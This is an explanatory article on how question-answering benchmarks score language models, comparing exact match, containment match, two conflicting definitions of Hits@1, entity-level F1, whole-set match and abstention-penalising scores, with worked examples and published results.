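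The results for Google's Flan-T5, one of the four models, are unusually direct evidence that a model learns a benchmark's answer format by training on it. Flan-T5 was trained on the training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but not those of TopiOCQA, a conversational benchmark. Its exact match score was 41.2% on Natural Questions, 58.1% on HotpotQA and 18.3% on TopiOCQA, while GPT-3.5 scored 1.4%, 5.7% and 2.7%. Yet on Natural Questions, Flan-T5's outputs contained 54.0% of the reference words and GPT-3.5's contained 58.0%.

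### EVOUNA: a looser rule for language models

The second study, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), produced EVOUNA, a collection of human-marked answers. The study compares FiD, fine-tuned on the benchmark, with four prompted systems on 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time or whose references were badly malformed.

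The matching rule differed between systems. FiD's answer had to equal a reference exactly, but a prompted system's output only had to contain one (a containment match). Ranks in this table run from 1 (best) to 5.

| System | Natural Questions: string match (%) | Natural Questions: human (%) | TriviaQA: string match (%) | TriviaQA: human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 59.2 (3) | 68.9 (4) | 73.5 (4) | 81.5 (4) |
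| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 (5) | 65.5 (5) | 71.0 (5) | 78.4 (5) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 (4) | 73.0 (3) | 76.7 (3) | 84.5 (3) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 (2) | 78.8 (2) | 82.1 (1) | 90.2 (1) |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 (1) | 79.9 (1) | 81.6 (2) | 89.6 (2) |

Only FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 change places on Natural Questions, where FiD leads by 1.3 points under string matching but trails by 4.1 according to the human judges. The same annotator marked both systems' answers, so a difference in strictness between annotators can't explain the swap. The two rankings are identical on TriviaQA.

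Wang and colleagues describe the two rankings as very different, and their paper contains a second set of human scores in which more pairs of systems change places. In that set, ChatGPT-3.5 scores 63.0% on Natural Questions and comes last. The second set is probably an error, because the paper's reported precision and recall for string matching reproduce the human scores in the table above but not those in the second set.

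The same precision and recall figures show why the ranking reversed on only one benchmark. On Natural Questions, string matching rejected 15% of FiD's correct answers and 20% to 24% of the prompted systems' correct answers, even though the prompted systems were matched with a looser rule. On TriviaQA, it rejected 9% to 10% of correct answers for all five systems, so the order stayed the same.

False credit, by contrast, helped ChatGPT-3.5 more than FiD. On Natural Questions, about 9% of ChatGPT-3.5's wrong answers were marked correct because they happened to contain a reference answer, compared with about 1% of FiD's. Without it, ChatGPT-3.5 would have trailed FiD by more. If Wang and colleagues had required exact equality from every system, the chatbots would probably have scored close to zero, as GPT-3.5 did in the instruction-following study.

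### The case for exact match

Anyone can run exact match on a laptop in seconds and get the same score years later, whereas a commercial model used as a judge can change or disappear. The rule is also simple enough for a reader to work out why a particular answer failed.

Exact match rarely gives false credit, despite the oddities of normalisation. In the instruction-following study it accepted one of 239 wrong answers. In EVOUNA, which applied exact match only to FiD, 99.6% of the answers it accepted on Natural Questions were correct, as were all of those it accepted on TriviaQA. An exact match score is therefore close to a lower bound on true accuracy. Exact match also ranks two systems correctly if it rejects similar shares of their correct answers. *Quasar* made a modest version of this argument in 2017, calling the metrics "far from perfect" but suggesting that comparisons between systems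 might still be meaningful. That was reasonable when every system had been trained on the benchmark.

Defenders can also blame prompts that don't tell the model what form the answer should take. A benchmark could require every system to put a short answer after a fixed label and then compare only that part. *BOS Summary* does this for models that reason before answering, by taking the text after "Answer:". *Flaw or Artifact?*, a 2025 study of how much scores vary with the wording of the prompt, supports the idea. It found that rigid matching rules exaggerate this variation, partly because they miss valid answers, but that well-designed rules gave scores about as stable as those from a language model judge.

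### Does a format instruction remove the disadvantage?

The LoCoMo result shows that a format instruction helps a great deal, but in the available comparisons it doesn't bring prompted systems level with fine-tuned ones. Exact match rejected more of InstructGPT's correct answers than of the fine-tuned systems', and putting 64 examples in its prompt removed only about half of that difference. Even with the examples, InstructGPT's exact-match score was 12 points below that of the weakest fine-tuned system.

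Newer models follow instructions much better than InstructGPT. Sekharan and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them unanswerable. They used an automatically optimised prompt and forced each prompted model to return its answer in a fixed data field, which left no room for an introductory sentence. They also fine-tuned three open models on 87,000 training questions. The table leaves out two weaker prompted models.

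| System | Exact match (%) | Matches on 4,990 answerable questions | Abstentions on 5,010 unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 71.4 | 3,576 | 3,563 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 85.2 | 3,937 | 4,584 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 86.7 | 4,220 | 4,446 |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 87.5 | 4,039 | 4,708 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 4,681 | 4,413 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 94.2 | 4,684 | 4,740 |

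All three fine-tuned models finish ahead of both Claude and Gemini, but the gap is far smaller than in 2023, when ChatGPT scored 18.1% on SQuAD 2.0 in a test that Sekharan and colleagues cite. Claude and Gemini, which were only prompted, score close to the 86.8% exact match that people achieve on the benchmark's official test set. That is roughly what one would expect from a capable reader who doesn't know the annotators' habits.

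The comparison between Claude and the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B suggests that those habits account for much of the gap. Claude abstained correctly more often, so Llama's whole lead comes from the answerable questions, where it matched a reference 744 more times. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, is unlikely to understand Wikipedia passages better than Claude Opus 4.6 does. It more likely learned where SQuAD's annotators tend to begin and end an answer.

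One question in the benchmark asks for an example of a problem that a particular travelling-salesman answer doesn't help to solve. All three reference answers copy part of the passage around "round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that writes "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is correct but scores zero on exact match. A format instruction can stop a model from adding an introduction, but it can't specify which of several reasonable phrases the annotators chose.

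A fairer metric could put Claude ahead of the small Llama, depending on how much difference in meaning it tolerates. Of Claude's answers to answerable questions, 888 matched no reference. A language model judge found 315 of these equivalent to a reference and another 493 partly equivalent. Adding only the 315 equivalent answers raises Claude's score to 88.4%, still below Llama's 90.9%. Giving partial credit in proportion to the judge's ratings raises it to 92.8%. Sekharan and colleagues didn't have the judge mark the fine-tuned models' answers. Doing so could raise Llama's score by up to 3.1 points, so the order of the two systems remains uncertain.

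The case of the fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B is clearer, because even if all 888 of Claude's unmatched answers were right, Claude would reach 94.1%, just short of Llama's 94.2%. This comparison relies on SQuAD's labels for which questions are unanswerable, and the judge's verdicts conflicted with many of them. Given only the passage and the question, the judge accepted over 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to questions labelled unanswerable.

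The two prompted models also swap ranks. Gemini leads Claude by 1.5 points under exact match, but Claude leads by 1.1 points when the judge's partial credit counts. If only full equivalence counts, Gemini stays ahead, with 89.1% against 88.4%. The reversal therefore comes from Claude's many partly equivalent answers, which add or leave out something the judge considered meaningful.

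## Hits@1 and credit for any correct entity

For WebQSP and CWQ, where many questions have several answers, papers usually report Hits@1 instead of exact match. The name comes from ranking tasks, where it has a clear meaning, but in papers on language models it refers to at least two scoring rules. The choice between them can change a system's score by several points.

### From ranked candidates to generated text

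Hits@k measures how often a correct item is among the first *k* in a ranked list. Researchers use it for link prediction, the task of filling gaps in a knowledge base. Given the incomplete triple (Switzerland, official language, ?), a system gives every entity in the knowledge base a score and sorts the entities from best to worst. If *r*ᵢ is the position of the true entity in test case *i*, then

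Hits@k = the average over all *i* of **1**[*r*ᵢ ≤ *k*]

TorchKGE, a software library for this task, hides first the head and then the tail of each triple and averages the two results. It reports a raw and a filtered score. Suppose the test triple is (Switzerland, official language, French) and the system ranks German first and French second. In the raw version, the system fails at *k* = 1 even though German is also an official language. The filtered version removes the other entities that the knowledge base records as correct, which moves French up to position 1. Without the filter, no system could score above 25% on four test triples that each hide one of Switzerland's four languages, because only one language can come first. The filter can't remove correct answers that the knowledge base doesn't record, so gaps in the data can still lower the score.

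Question answering needs a slightly different definition because the reference is a set of answers. In OpenCSR, a project on open-ended commonsense questions, each system returns a set of weighted concepts. A question counts as a hit if at least one of the *K* highest-weighted concepts is correct. With *K* = 1, this is the original sense of Hits@1 for questions, which requires the top-ranked answer to be in the reference set.

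Both definitions assume that the system ranks its candidates. A language model that writes "German, French, Italian and Romansh" lists the languages in order but doesn't give each one a score, and the order may only reflect how people usually list them. The evaluator therefore has to decide which answer to count as ranked first.

### Two rules with one name

Let *P*ᵢ be the list of answers that a system gives to question *i*, *p*ᵢ₁ the first answer on that list, and *G*ᵢ the reference set. Papers use the name Hits@1, or Hit@1, for the average of either of these marks:

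first-answer Hits@1: **1**[*p*ᵢ₁ ∈ *G*ᵢ]

any-hit: **1**[*P*ᵢ ∩ *G*ᵢ ≠ ∅]

The first requires the system's first answer to be correct. The second requires only that the two sets overlap.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the first-answer rule to score their system, READS, in *LLM-Based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering*. In their example, the correct answer is "apple" and the model replies "pear, apple, banana". The reply scores 0 because "pear" comes first. They also give the overlap formula, under which the same reply would score 1, and call it a miscalculation that makes Hits@1 too high.

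Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) score an almost identical case the opposite way in *Ontology-Guided Reverse Thinking Makes Large Language Models Stronger*. They ask what religion India follows, and the reference answer is Hinduism. They give the reply "Christianity, Hinduism, Islam" a Hit@1 of 1. They define Hit@1 as whether the most probable of a model's outputs contains the correct answer. Their system produces only one output per question, so they see no need to select anything.

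Xu and colleagues take the "1" in Hits@1 to mean one entity, while Liu and colleagues take it to mean one whole response, which may name any number of entities. The second reading is coherent, but it drops the restriction that made Hits@1 demanding in link prediction, where only one entity can rank first. Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge this by describing their Hit@1 as a measure of answer coverage and by also reporting F1 because a prediction may contain invalid content.

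The two rules give these marks to the Switzerland outputs, if the program ignores case and splits each output at the commas.

| Output | First-answer Hits@1 | Any-hit |
|---|---|---|
| A: "German" | 1 | 1 |
| B: "English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Romansh" | 0 | 1 |
| C: "german, french, italian, romansh" | 1 | 1 |

If the program doesn't ignore case, output C scores 0 under both rules. If it does, both rules give A and C the same score, although A leaves out three of the four languages. The first-answer rule penalises B only because "English" comes first. If B began with "German, English", the same seven names would score 1.

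Any-hit is never lower than first-answer Hits@1 on the same outputs, and the two are equal when a system gives one answer per question. Any-hit is equivalent to Hits@k with *k* set to the number of answers the system gives. Two systems can therefore both have an any-hit of 80% while giving very different numbers of answers.

### Mislabelled scores

The confusion affects many published scores. In a footnote to the SubgraphRAG paper, Li and colleagues state that the Hit@1 scores reported for the systems they compare against are actually any-hit scores. They call any-hit "Hit" and list it in a separate column from Hit@1. On a subset of WebQSP that excludes questions whose answers are missing from the knowledge base, Hit was 2 to 8 points higher than Hit@1, depending on the system.

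Xu and colleagues make the same complaint about RoG, and their table links to a response from RoG's author. They reran RoG with the first-answer rule and got a WebQSP score about six points below the published one. That gap is close to the difference between RoG's two scores in Li and colleagues' table. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeat the correction in *Memory-augmented Query Reconstruction for LLM-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, but that paper has the same first author as the READS paper, so it adds no independent support.

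When two scoring rules share a name, scores from both can end up in the same column of a table. The READS paper and Liu and colleagues' paper both list a WebQSP score of 68.7% for NSM, a system from 2021. The READS paper compares it with the first-answer score of READS, while Liu and colleagues' paper compares it with an any-hit score. Unless NSM scores the same under both rules, at least one of these comparisons mixes them.

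A paper's other numbers sometimes show which rule it used. Recall here is the share of the reference entities that the system named. Any question with recall above zero has at least one correct answer and so gets full credit under any-hit, which means average recall can't exceed any-hit. READS has a recall of 86.0% and a Hits@1 of 84.0% on WebQSP, so its Hits@1 can't be any-hit. A Hits@1 above recall is possible under either rule, so it doesn't show which one a paper used.

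Some papers also call Hits@1 "exact match". *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "exact match accuracy (Hits@1)", and Zhao and colleagues use the same phrase for KnowPath. Neither description includes a formula. Both refer to earlier work for the metric, which is probably how the label spread.

Sun and colleagues probably didn't mean exact match in the SQuAD sense. One of their baselines, ChatGPT with chain-of-thought prompting, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and several sentences of reasoning can't exactly match a short entity name. Yet this baseline scored 62.2% on WebQSP, so the scoring program must have either extracted a short answer first or accepted outputs that contain the reference. The released code, IDEA-FinAI's *ToG*, has a separate evaluation script that users run on the system's saved results.

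Sun and colleagues sensibly left Tan and colleagues' ChatGPT results out of their comparison on the grounds that those results didn't use standard exact match. But readers can't tell from the phrase "exact match accuracy (Hits@1)" whether the remaining scores in the table all follow the same rule.

### Containment match and its variants

Both forms of Hits@1 require a list of answers. If a model writes a paragraph instead, a program can search the text for the reference strings. This is called containment match. Its basic form accepts output *ŷ* if the normalised reference *n*(*g*) occurs anywhere in *n*(*ŷ*). If a question has several reference answers and any one is enough, containment match computes any-hit without splitting the output into separate answers.

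Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *Tree-of-Traversals*, call this metric Exact Match Included, or EM-in. They use it because language models tend to answer in sentences of varying form. They note that the metric is common but that people often call it exact match.

EM-in differs from any-hit when a question has several answers. Markowitz and colleagues check whether the output contains each reference answer and average the results. If case is ignored, output A scores 0.25 on the Switzerland question because it contains one of the four languages, while B and C both score 1. EM-in therefore penalises missing entities but not extra ones, while any-hit penalises neither as long as one entity is correct.

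A two-way version accepts the answer if either the answer or the reference contains the other. The Python library llmp has a function that does this after normalising both strings in the same way as the SQuAD rule. Checking whether the reference contains the answer helps when the reference is longer. In *Ground Truth (ans_full) and Auto Eavluation*, a post on the AIcrowd forum, a competition participant complained that the scoring script had marked the correct answer "1957" wrong on a question about when an artist released his first studio album. The reference was a full sentence about Chuck Berry. The script appears to have used a language model as judge, but one-way containment would have rejected the answer too.

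The two-way rule needs a special case for empty strings. An empty string counts as part of every other string, so a system that returned nothing would otherwise be marked correct on every question. The llmp function prevents this by requiring the two strings to be equal if either is empty after normalisation.

A third variant checks only the start of the output, such as the first 50 tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so 50 of them make a few sentences of English. The limit removes accidental matches late in a long response. However, 50 tokens can still fit a list of 20 or more languages, and the limit can fail a model that reasons for a paragraph before giving a correct answer.

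The examples in this table are invented, except the Chuck Berry case and the Australian dollar case, which is the WebQSP example mentioned earlier. The two right-hand columns follow from the rules.

| Reference | Output | Correct? | Reference inside output | Either inside the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | It could be Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra or Perth. | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| Canberra | The capital is Sydney, not Canberra. | No | Accepted | Accepted |
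| Canberra | Either Sydney or Canberra. | Unclear | Accepted | Accepted |
| Oman | Romania | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5 | 15 | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| New York City | York | No | Rejected | Accepted |
| Sentence giving 1957 as the year | 1957 | Yes | Rejected | Accepted |
| AUD | Australian dollar | Yes | Rejected | Rejected |

Very short references cause the most absurd errors. In lower case, "Oman" is inside "Romania", "Romansh" and "woman", and "US" is inside "Russia". A program can avoid these matches, and stop "5" from matching "15", by comparing whole words. But it still matches a place name inside a longer one, such as "York" in "New York City" or "Guinea" in "Papua New Guinea".

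Negated and hedged answers are harder to handle because the reference does appear in the text. A program would have to understand the sentence to know that the speaker has ruled Canberra out. Deciding whether a hedged answer deserves credit also takes judgment. The evaluation software FlagEvalMM includes grading instructions for a language model, with an example question that asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. One sample reply offers three possible pairs of names, starting with the correct pair, Malia and Sasha. The judge is instructed to mark this reply wrong, but containment match would accept it. The same instructions allow hedging if the answer includes the whole reference and nothing incorrect, a distinction that a string search can't make.

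False credit of this kind is most common for systems that give long answers, such as ChatGPT-3.5 in Wang and colleagues' test. Containment match removes much of the disadvantage that prompted systems have under exact match, but it introduces an error that favours them.

### How longer lists raise any-hit

Adding a name to a list can turn an any-hit failure into a success, but never the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's best guess is correct on 60% of questions. On another 12% the second guess is the first correct one, on 6% the third, on 4% the fourth and on 3% the fifth. The score then depends on how many guesses the system includes:

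| Names per question | First-answer Hits@1 (%) | Any-hit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 72 |
| 3 | 60 | 78 |
| 4 | 60 | 82 |
| 5 | 60 | 85 |

The system's knowledge is the same in every row. A rival that gives one name per question and is correct 75% of the time leads by 15 points under the first-answer rule but trails the five-name version by 10 points under any-hit. When a question has few plausible answers, a system could succeed under any-hit without any knowledge of the subject. For example, a program that answered every question about a country's official language with the same 50 major languages would rarely miss.

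List length can affect results even when researchers aren't gaming the metric. Li and colleagues tested SubgraphRAG on a subset of CWQ with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which received 100, 200 or 500 triples from the knowledge base for each question. Going from 100 to 500 triples raised any-hit by 2.8 points but first-answer Hits@1 by only 1.1. Another of their scores, which penalises wrong answers more than missing ones, fell by 1.4 points. With more candidates available, the model probably included more of them in its answers, both right and wrong.

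Prompts also influence list length. SubgraphRAG prompts the model for a list of answers, while prompting for "the answer" tends to produce one name. If two systems' prompts differ in this way, some of the gap between their any-hit scores may come from the prompts. Reporting the average number of answers each system gives per question would help readers judge how much, and it takes almost no effort.

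### The case for any-hit

Despite these problems, any-hit can be a better choice than the first-answer rule, mainly because the order of a generated list may be meaningless. READS is an example, even though its developers advocate the first-answer rule. Its language model chooses a position in the retrieved part of the knowledge base, and the system returns all the entities at that position. This step doesn't rank the entities, so which one comes first probably depends on how the program reads them from the database.

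If a system gives *n* answers in random order and *c* of them are correct, the first one is correct with probability *c*/*n*, which is the precision of the list. First-answer Hits@1 is therefore a noisy estimate of precision when the list is unranked. Output B has four correct languages out of seven, so it would pass in 57% of random orders. A researcher who wants to measure precision can calculate it from the whole list and avoid the noise.

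Reference sets can also be incomplete. If a system first names a correct entity that is missing from the set and then names several that are listed, the first-answer rule marks the response wrong, while any-hit accepts it. A system that names only the missing entity gets no credit under either rule. Systems that give short answers therefore tend to miss more credit because of incomplete references, and this uneven error can reverse a ranking.

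Supporters of any-hit can also argue that one correct entity is often all a user needs, as in the earlier example of the Swiss letter. This is convincing only if the user can recognise the correct entity. An expert who checks a list of suggestions against other sources may lose little from a few wrong ones. But a letter writer who receives output B and takes the first language listed will write in English, which isn't official, and one who picks at random has a 43% chance of choosing a language that isn't official. First-answer Hits@1 better describes the result for the writer who takes the first language, and precision better describes it for the one who picks at random.

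Limiting every system to the same number of answers would keep most of the benefits of any-hit. If each system may give at most three answers, and a question counts as a hit when at least one is correct, the metric is again Hits@k with a fixed *k*, as in OpenCSR. The order of the answers doesn't matter, and a system can no longer raise its score by giving more than three.

### Hits@k for a model's next tokens

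*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the name Hits@k for a different metric. A language model generates text by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then choosing one, often the most probable. This metric counts a hit if any of the *k* most probable tokens matches the correct answer, even if the model outputs something different. In the paper's example, a model outputs Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia.

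They intend the metric to measure what a model has stored rather than what it outputs. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% on Hits@1 and 57.9% on Hits@5. Most of their comparisons use *k* = 100.

Hits@k ranks models differently from answer accuracy. On questions about the most popular DBpedia entities, Llama 2 70B answered 16.0% correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 9.8%. On Hits@k with *k* = 100, Llama 2 70B scored 70.5% and Llama 3 8B scored 90.5%. Tao and colleagues take the different rankings as a sign that Hits@k measures a real internal property of the models. This argument is weak because a metric that gives a lot of false credit would also rank models differently from accuracy.

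This rule probably gives false credit. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, and any of the model's 100 tokens can match. The token "land" would match Switzerland, Finland and Poland. Alibaba's Qwen2 1.5B, a very small model, answered 1.2% of the same questions correctly but scored 75.3% under this rule.

Vocabulary size may also distort the comparison. The three lowest scores belong to the two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, which have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Llama 3. A larger vocabulary contains more long tokens, which have more three-character sequences that could match by accident.

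Another experiment in the paper is better evidence that models have more knowledge than their answers show. The prompts allowed the models to answer "unsure". When Tao and colleagues blocked the tokens for that reply, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the popular entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. The "unsure" option had evidently kept the model from giving some correct answers, but 23.0% is still far below its Hits@100 of 92.1%.

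## Scoring the whole set of answers

Unlike either form of Hits@1, set-based metrics score outputs A and C differently, because they count both the reference entities a system leaves out and the wrong entities it adds. The order of the names does not affect the score.

### Precision, recall and F1 over entities

Suppose a system names *n* different entities, the reference set contains *g*, and *c* entities are in both. Then

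precision = *c* / *n*

recall = *c* / *g*

F1 = 2*c* / (*n* + *g*)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in the token-level version. Whole-set match is 1 if the predicted set equals the reference set and 0 otherwise. If the program ignores case and splits each output at the commas, the Switzerland outputs score as follows.

| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | First-answer Hits@1 | Whole-set match |
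|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one correct language | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| B: four correct, three wrong | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| C: the four correct languages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

F1 ranks B above A, the reverse of first-answer Hits@1. A omits three languages and B adds three wrong ones. F1 weights these two kinds of error equally, so B scores higher because it has more correct names. Someone who can't tell which of B's names are wrong might still prefer A.

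Like any-hit, F1 can reward guessing, but only when the guess is likely enough to be correct. Adding a name that is correct with probability *p* changes the expected score from 2*c* / (*n* + *g*) to 2(*c* + *p*) / (*n* + *g* + 1), which is higher when *p* is more than half the current F1. Output A has an F1 of 0.40, so adding another language with a better than 20% chance of being correct would raise its expected score.

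Some papers report precision under another name. *TIARA* (2022) describes a fine-tuned system that returns an unranked set of entities. To get a Hits@1 score, its developers drew one answer at random for each question and repeated this 100 times, which in effect estimates precision.

Scoring programs also need a rule for empty sets, because precision is 0/0 when a system returns no answers. *T2S-Metrics* (Taghzouti, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a software library for scoring SPARQL queries, includes a separate version of F1 with its own rule for empty sets. The rule affects scores on the few WebQSP questions that have no reference answer.

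### Averaging over questions or over answers

There are two ways to combine the results for *N* questions. The macro-average calculates F1 for each question and takes the mean. The micro-average first adds up the counts for the whole test:

macro-F1 = (1/*N*) × the sum over *i* of 2*c*ᵢ / (*n*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)

micro-F1 = 2 × (sum of *c*ᵢ) / (sum of *n*ᵢ + sum of *g*ᵢ)

Micro-F1 is a weighted mean of the per-question F1 scores, weighting question *i* by *n*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ. A question with many reference answers therefore counts far more than a question with one.

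In an invented test, nine questions have one reference answer each and a tenth has 91. System X answers the nine single-answer questions correctly and gives only one of the 91 answers to the tenth. Its macro-F1 is 0.90 and its micro-F1 is 0.18. System Y gives all 91 answers but gives one wrong answer to each single-answer question, so its macro-F1 is 0.10 and its micro-F1 is 0.91.

WebQSP has a milder form of this imbalance, so Li and colleagues added micro-F1 to the usual macro-F1. On the WebQSP questions whose answers are in the knowledge base, SubgraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini scores 78.3% macro-F1 and 58.4% micro-F1. On the corresponding CWQ questions, fewer of which have several answers, it scores 61.1% and 58.9%.

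Macro-F1 better describes the experience of someone who asks one question at a time. Micro-F1 suits a job such as filling a database, where every entity is a separate piece of work. Micro-F1 is noisier, because a handful of long lists can largely determine the score.

### Whole-set match and the two meanings of EM

*KBQA-R1* (2026) uses whole-set match, which it calls exact match (EM), to score a fine-tuned system that explores Freebase step by step. Whole-set match cannot exceed macro-F1 on the same outputs. It suits tasks such as the Swiss form, where an incomplete list is useless.

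Whole-set match is very strict when the list of correct answers is long. A system that adds no wrong entities and finds each correct one with 95% probability, independently of the others, gets a complete list of four 81% of the time and a complete list of twenty 36% of the time. A system that names 99 of 100 correct entities scores zero, the same as a system that names none.

EM has another meaning on GrailQA, a benchmark of about 64,000 questions over Freebase. Many GrailQA systems write a logical form, a formal query that a program runs on the knowledge base. *Beyond I.I.D* (2020), the paper that introduced GrailQA, defines EM as the share of questions for which the system's logical form is equivalent to the reference one. A program turns both forms into graphs and checks whether they have the same structure and labels, ignoring arbitrary differences such as the order of conditions. The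 paper reports F1 over the answer sets separately.

A query can return the right set without matching the reference query. For example, a system might look up the languages spoken in Switzerland for a question about its official languages. If the knowledge base lists the same four under both relations, the answer passes whole-set match but the query fails exact match (EM) on logical forms. The reverse can't happen, because equivalent queries return the same entities from the same knowledge base, so EM on logical forms is the stricter metric. It rejects answers that are right by luck, but it can't score a model that names entities without writing a query.

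Both meanings are in current use. *Beyond Seen Data* (2025) reports EM and F1 in the manner of the GrailQA leaderboard, as *TIARA* did. *KBQA-R1* defines EM over answer sets but lists its score in the same column as the EM scores of older systems:

| System | EM on GrailQA (%) | F1 on GrailQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KBQA-R1 | 83.9 | 86.1 |
| TIARA | 75.3 | 81.9 |
| DecAF | 72.5 | 81.4 |

The older EM scores are probably based on logical forms, at least for TIARA. If so, KBQA-R1's 8.6-point lead over TIARA comes partly from its easier definition of EM, and its 4.2-point lead on F1 is the safer comparison. The gap between EM and F1 fits this explanation: it is 2.2 points for KBQA-R1 and 6.6 for TIARA. On the questions most like the training data, KBQA-R1 leads DecAF by 1.3 points on EM but trails it by 0.9 on F1. Mixed definitions could cause that reversal, but DecAF may also give more answers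 that are nearly complete.

### A score that prefers silence to a wrong answer

F1 and whole-set match give zero both to a wrong answer and to no answer, so a system loses nothing by guessing. Li and colleagues' truth-grounded score changes this. It adapts a scheme from *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems that look up information before answering, which gives 1 for a perfect response, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. Li and colleagues mark each entity separately and also consider whether the knowledge base contains the answer:

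| Output | Answer is in the knowledge base | Answer is not in the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entity | +1 | no separate mark |
| Wrong entity | −1 | see the last two rows |
| No answer | 0 | +1 |
| Entity found among the retrieved triples | no separate mark | −1 |
| Entity not found among the retrieved triples | no separate mark | −1.5 |

The program divides each question's total by the number of answers the system gave, averages over the questions and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100.

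For an answered question in the first column, the mark before rescaling is (*c* − (*n* − *c*)) / *n*, which equals 2 × precision − 1. Outputs A and C both get 1, and B gets 0.14. The score ignores missing entities once a system has given any answer. The best way to maximise it is to name only the entity most likely to be correct, so the score can supplement F1 but can't replace it.

The rule for unsupported answers is harsher. If the knowledge base lacks the answer, a system's score rises when it declines to answer and falls most when it names an entity that its search didn't return. This penalty applies even if the model learned the correct answer in training.

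*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products on the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 factual questions, 18 of which the documents didn't answer. Over three rounds, Google's product was asked those 18 questions a total of 54 times and answered 53 times. Of those answers, 33 were correct, but the scoring rule counted all 53 as errors. That is reasonable for a company that needs every statement to come from its own documents, but someone who only wants the fact would have found the 33 correct answers useful.

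Whether a system should answer when unsure depends on how much harm an error does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a rule for a test that awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". If a mistake loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the system's chance of being right is above *t*. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 points sets it at 90%.

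For a single answer that may be in the knowledge base, the truth-grounded score uses a penalty of 1, which treats a wrong answer as doing as much harm as a right one does good. That penalty seems too lenient for a question about drug interactions, where a doctor might act on the answer, but too strict for a researcher who wants a list of leads and will check each one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also recommends telling the model the threshold in the prompt, since otherwise the test partly measures how cautious a system is. SubgraphRAG's prompt doesn't mention a penalty. The fine-tuned RoG never declined to answer in Li and colleagues' tests, so some of the difference between these systems' truth-grounded scores may come from how readily each one declines.

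A penalty can reverse a ranking. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, Google's product had higher plain accuracy than OpenAI's, 96.8% against 94.8%. With a penalty of 4, OpenAI's scored higher, 0.86 against 0.79, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. All three researchers work for the company that makes the third product tested, which came last on both measures.

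### ListQA: matching list elements with a language model

To compute a set metric, an evaluator must decide whether two names refer to the same entity. Freebase systems can compare identifiers, but free text has none. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) uses a language model for this step.

ListQA has 9,045 questions written by people from Wikipedia tables, each with a reference list of three to ten items. Some ask for a flat list, such as the films that won a certain award between 2017 and 2022. Others also ask for details of each item, such as a stadium's city and capacity. Models normally answer from memory, and the scoring program then works in four steps:

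1. Extract the numbered items from the output and the reference.
2. Pair each output item with at most one reference item so that the pairs share as many words as possible overall.
3. Ask GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whether each pair matches in meaning.
4. Count unpaired and rejected items as errors, and calculate precision, recall and F1 for the question.

One-to-one pairing stops a system from earning credit twice by naming the same thing in two ways. For the award question, a model named three of the four winning films and one that hadn't won, which gives precision, recall and F1 of 0.75. Facts outside the numbered list earn no credit. In one example, a model put the results of three basketball teams in a sentence after its list, and the program treated those results as missing.

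To check the metric, human graders marked 3,313 list items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B. The judge model agreed with them on 92.8% of items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.793. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because most items were wrong, so two graders who both rejected most items at random would agree about 65% of the time. A simple word-overlap rule reached 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.735.

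The table gives F1 for some of the 34 models tested up to spring 2026. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before answering.

| Model | Reasoning | All questions (%) | Flat lists (%) | Lists with details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 60.7 | 67.7 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 56.4 | 63.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 40.1 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 37.9 | 46.2 | 25.7 |
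| GPT-5.4 | No | 36.5 | 44.5 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 35.0 | 42.1 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | No | 29.3 | 36.7 | 18.3 |

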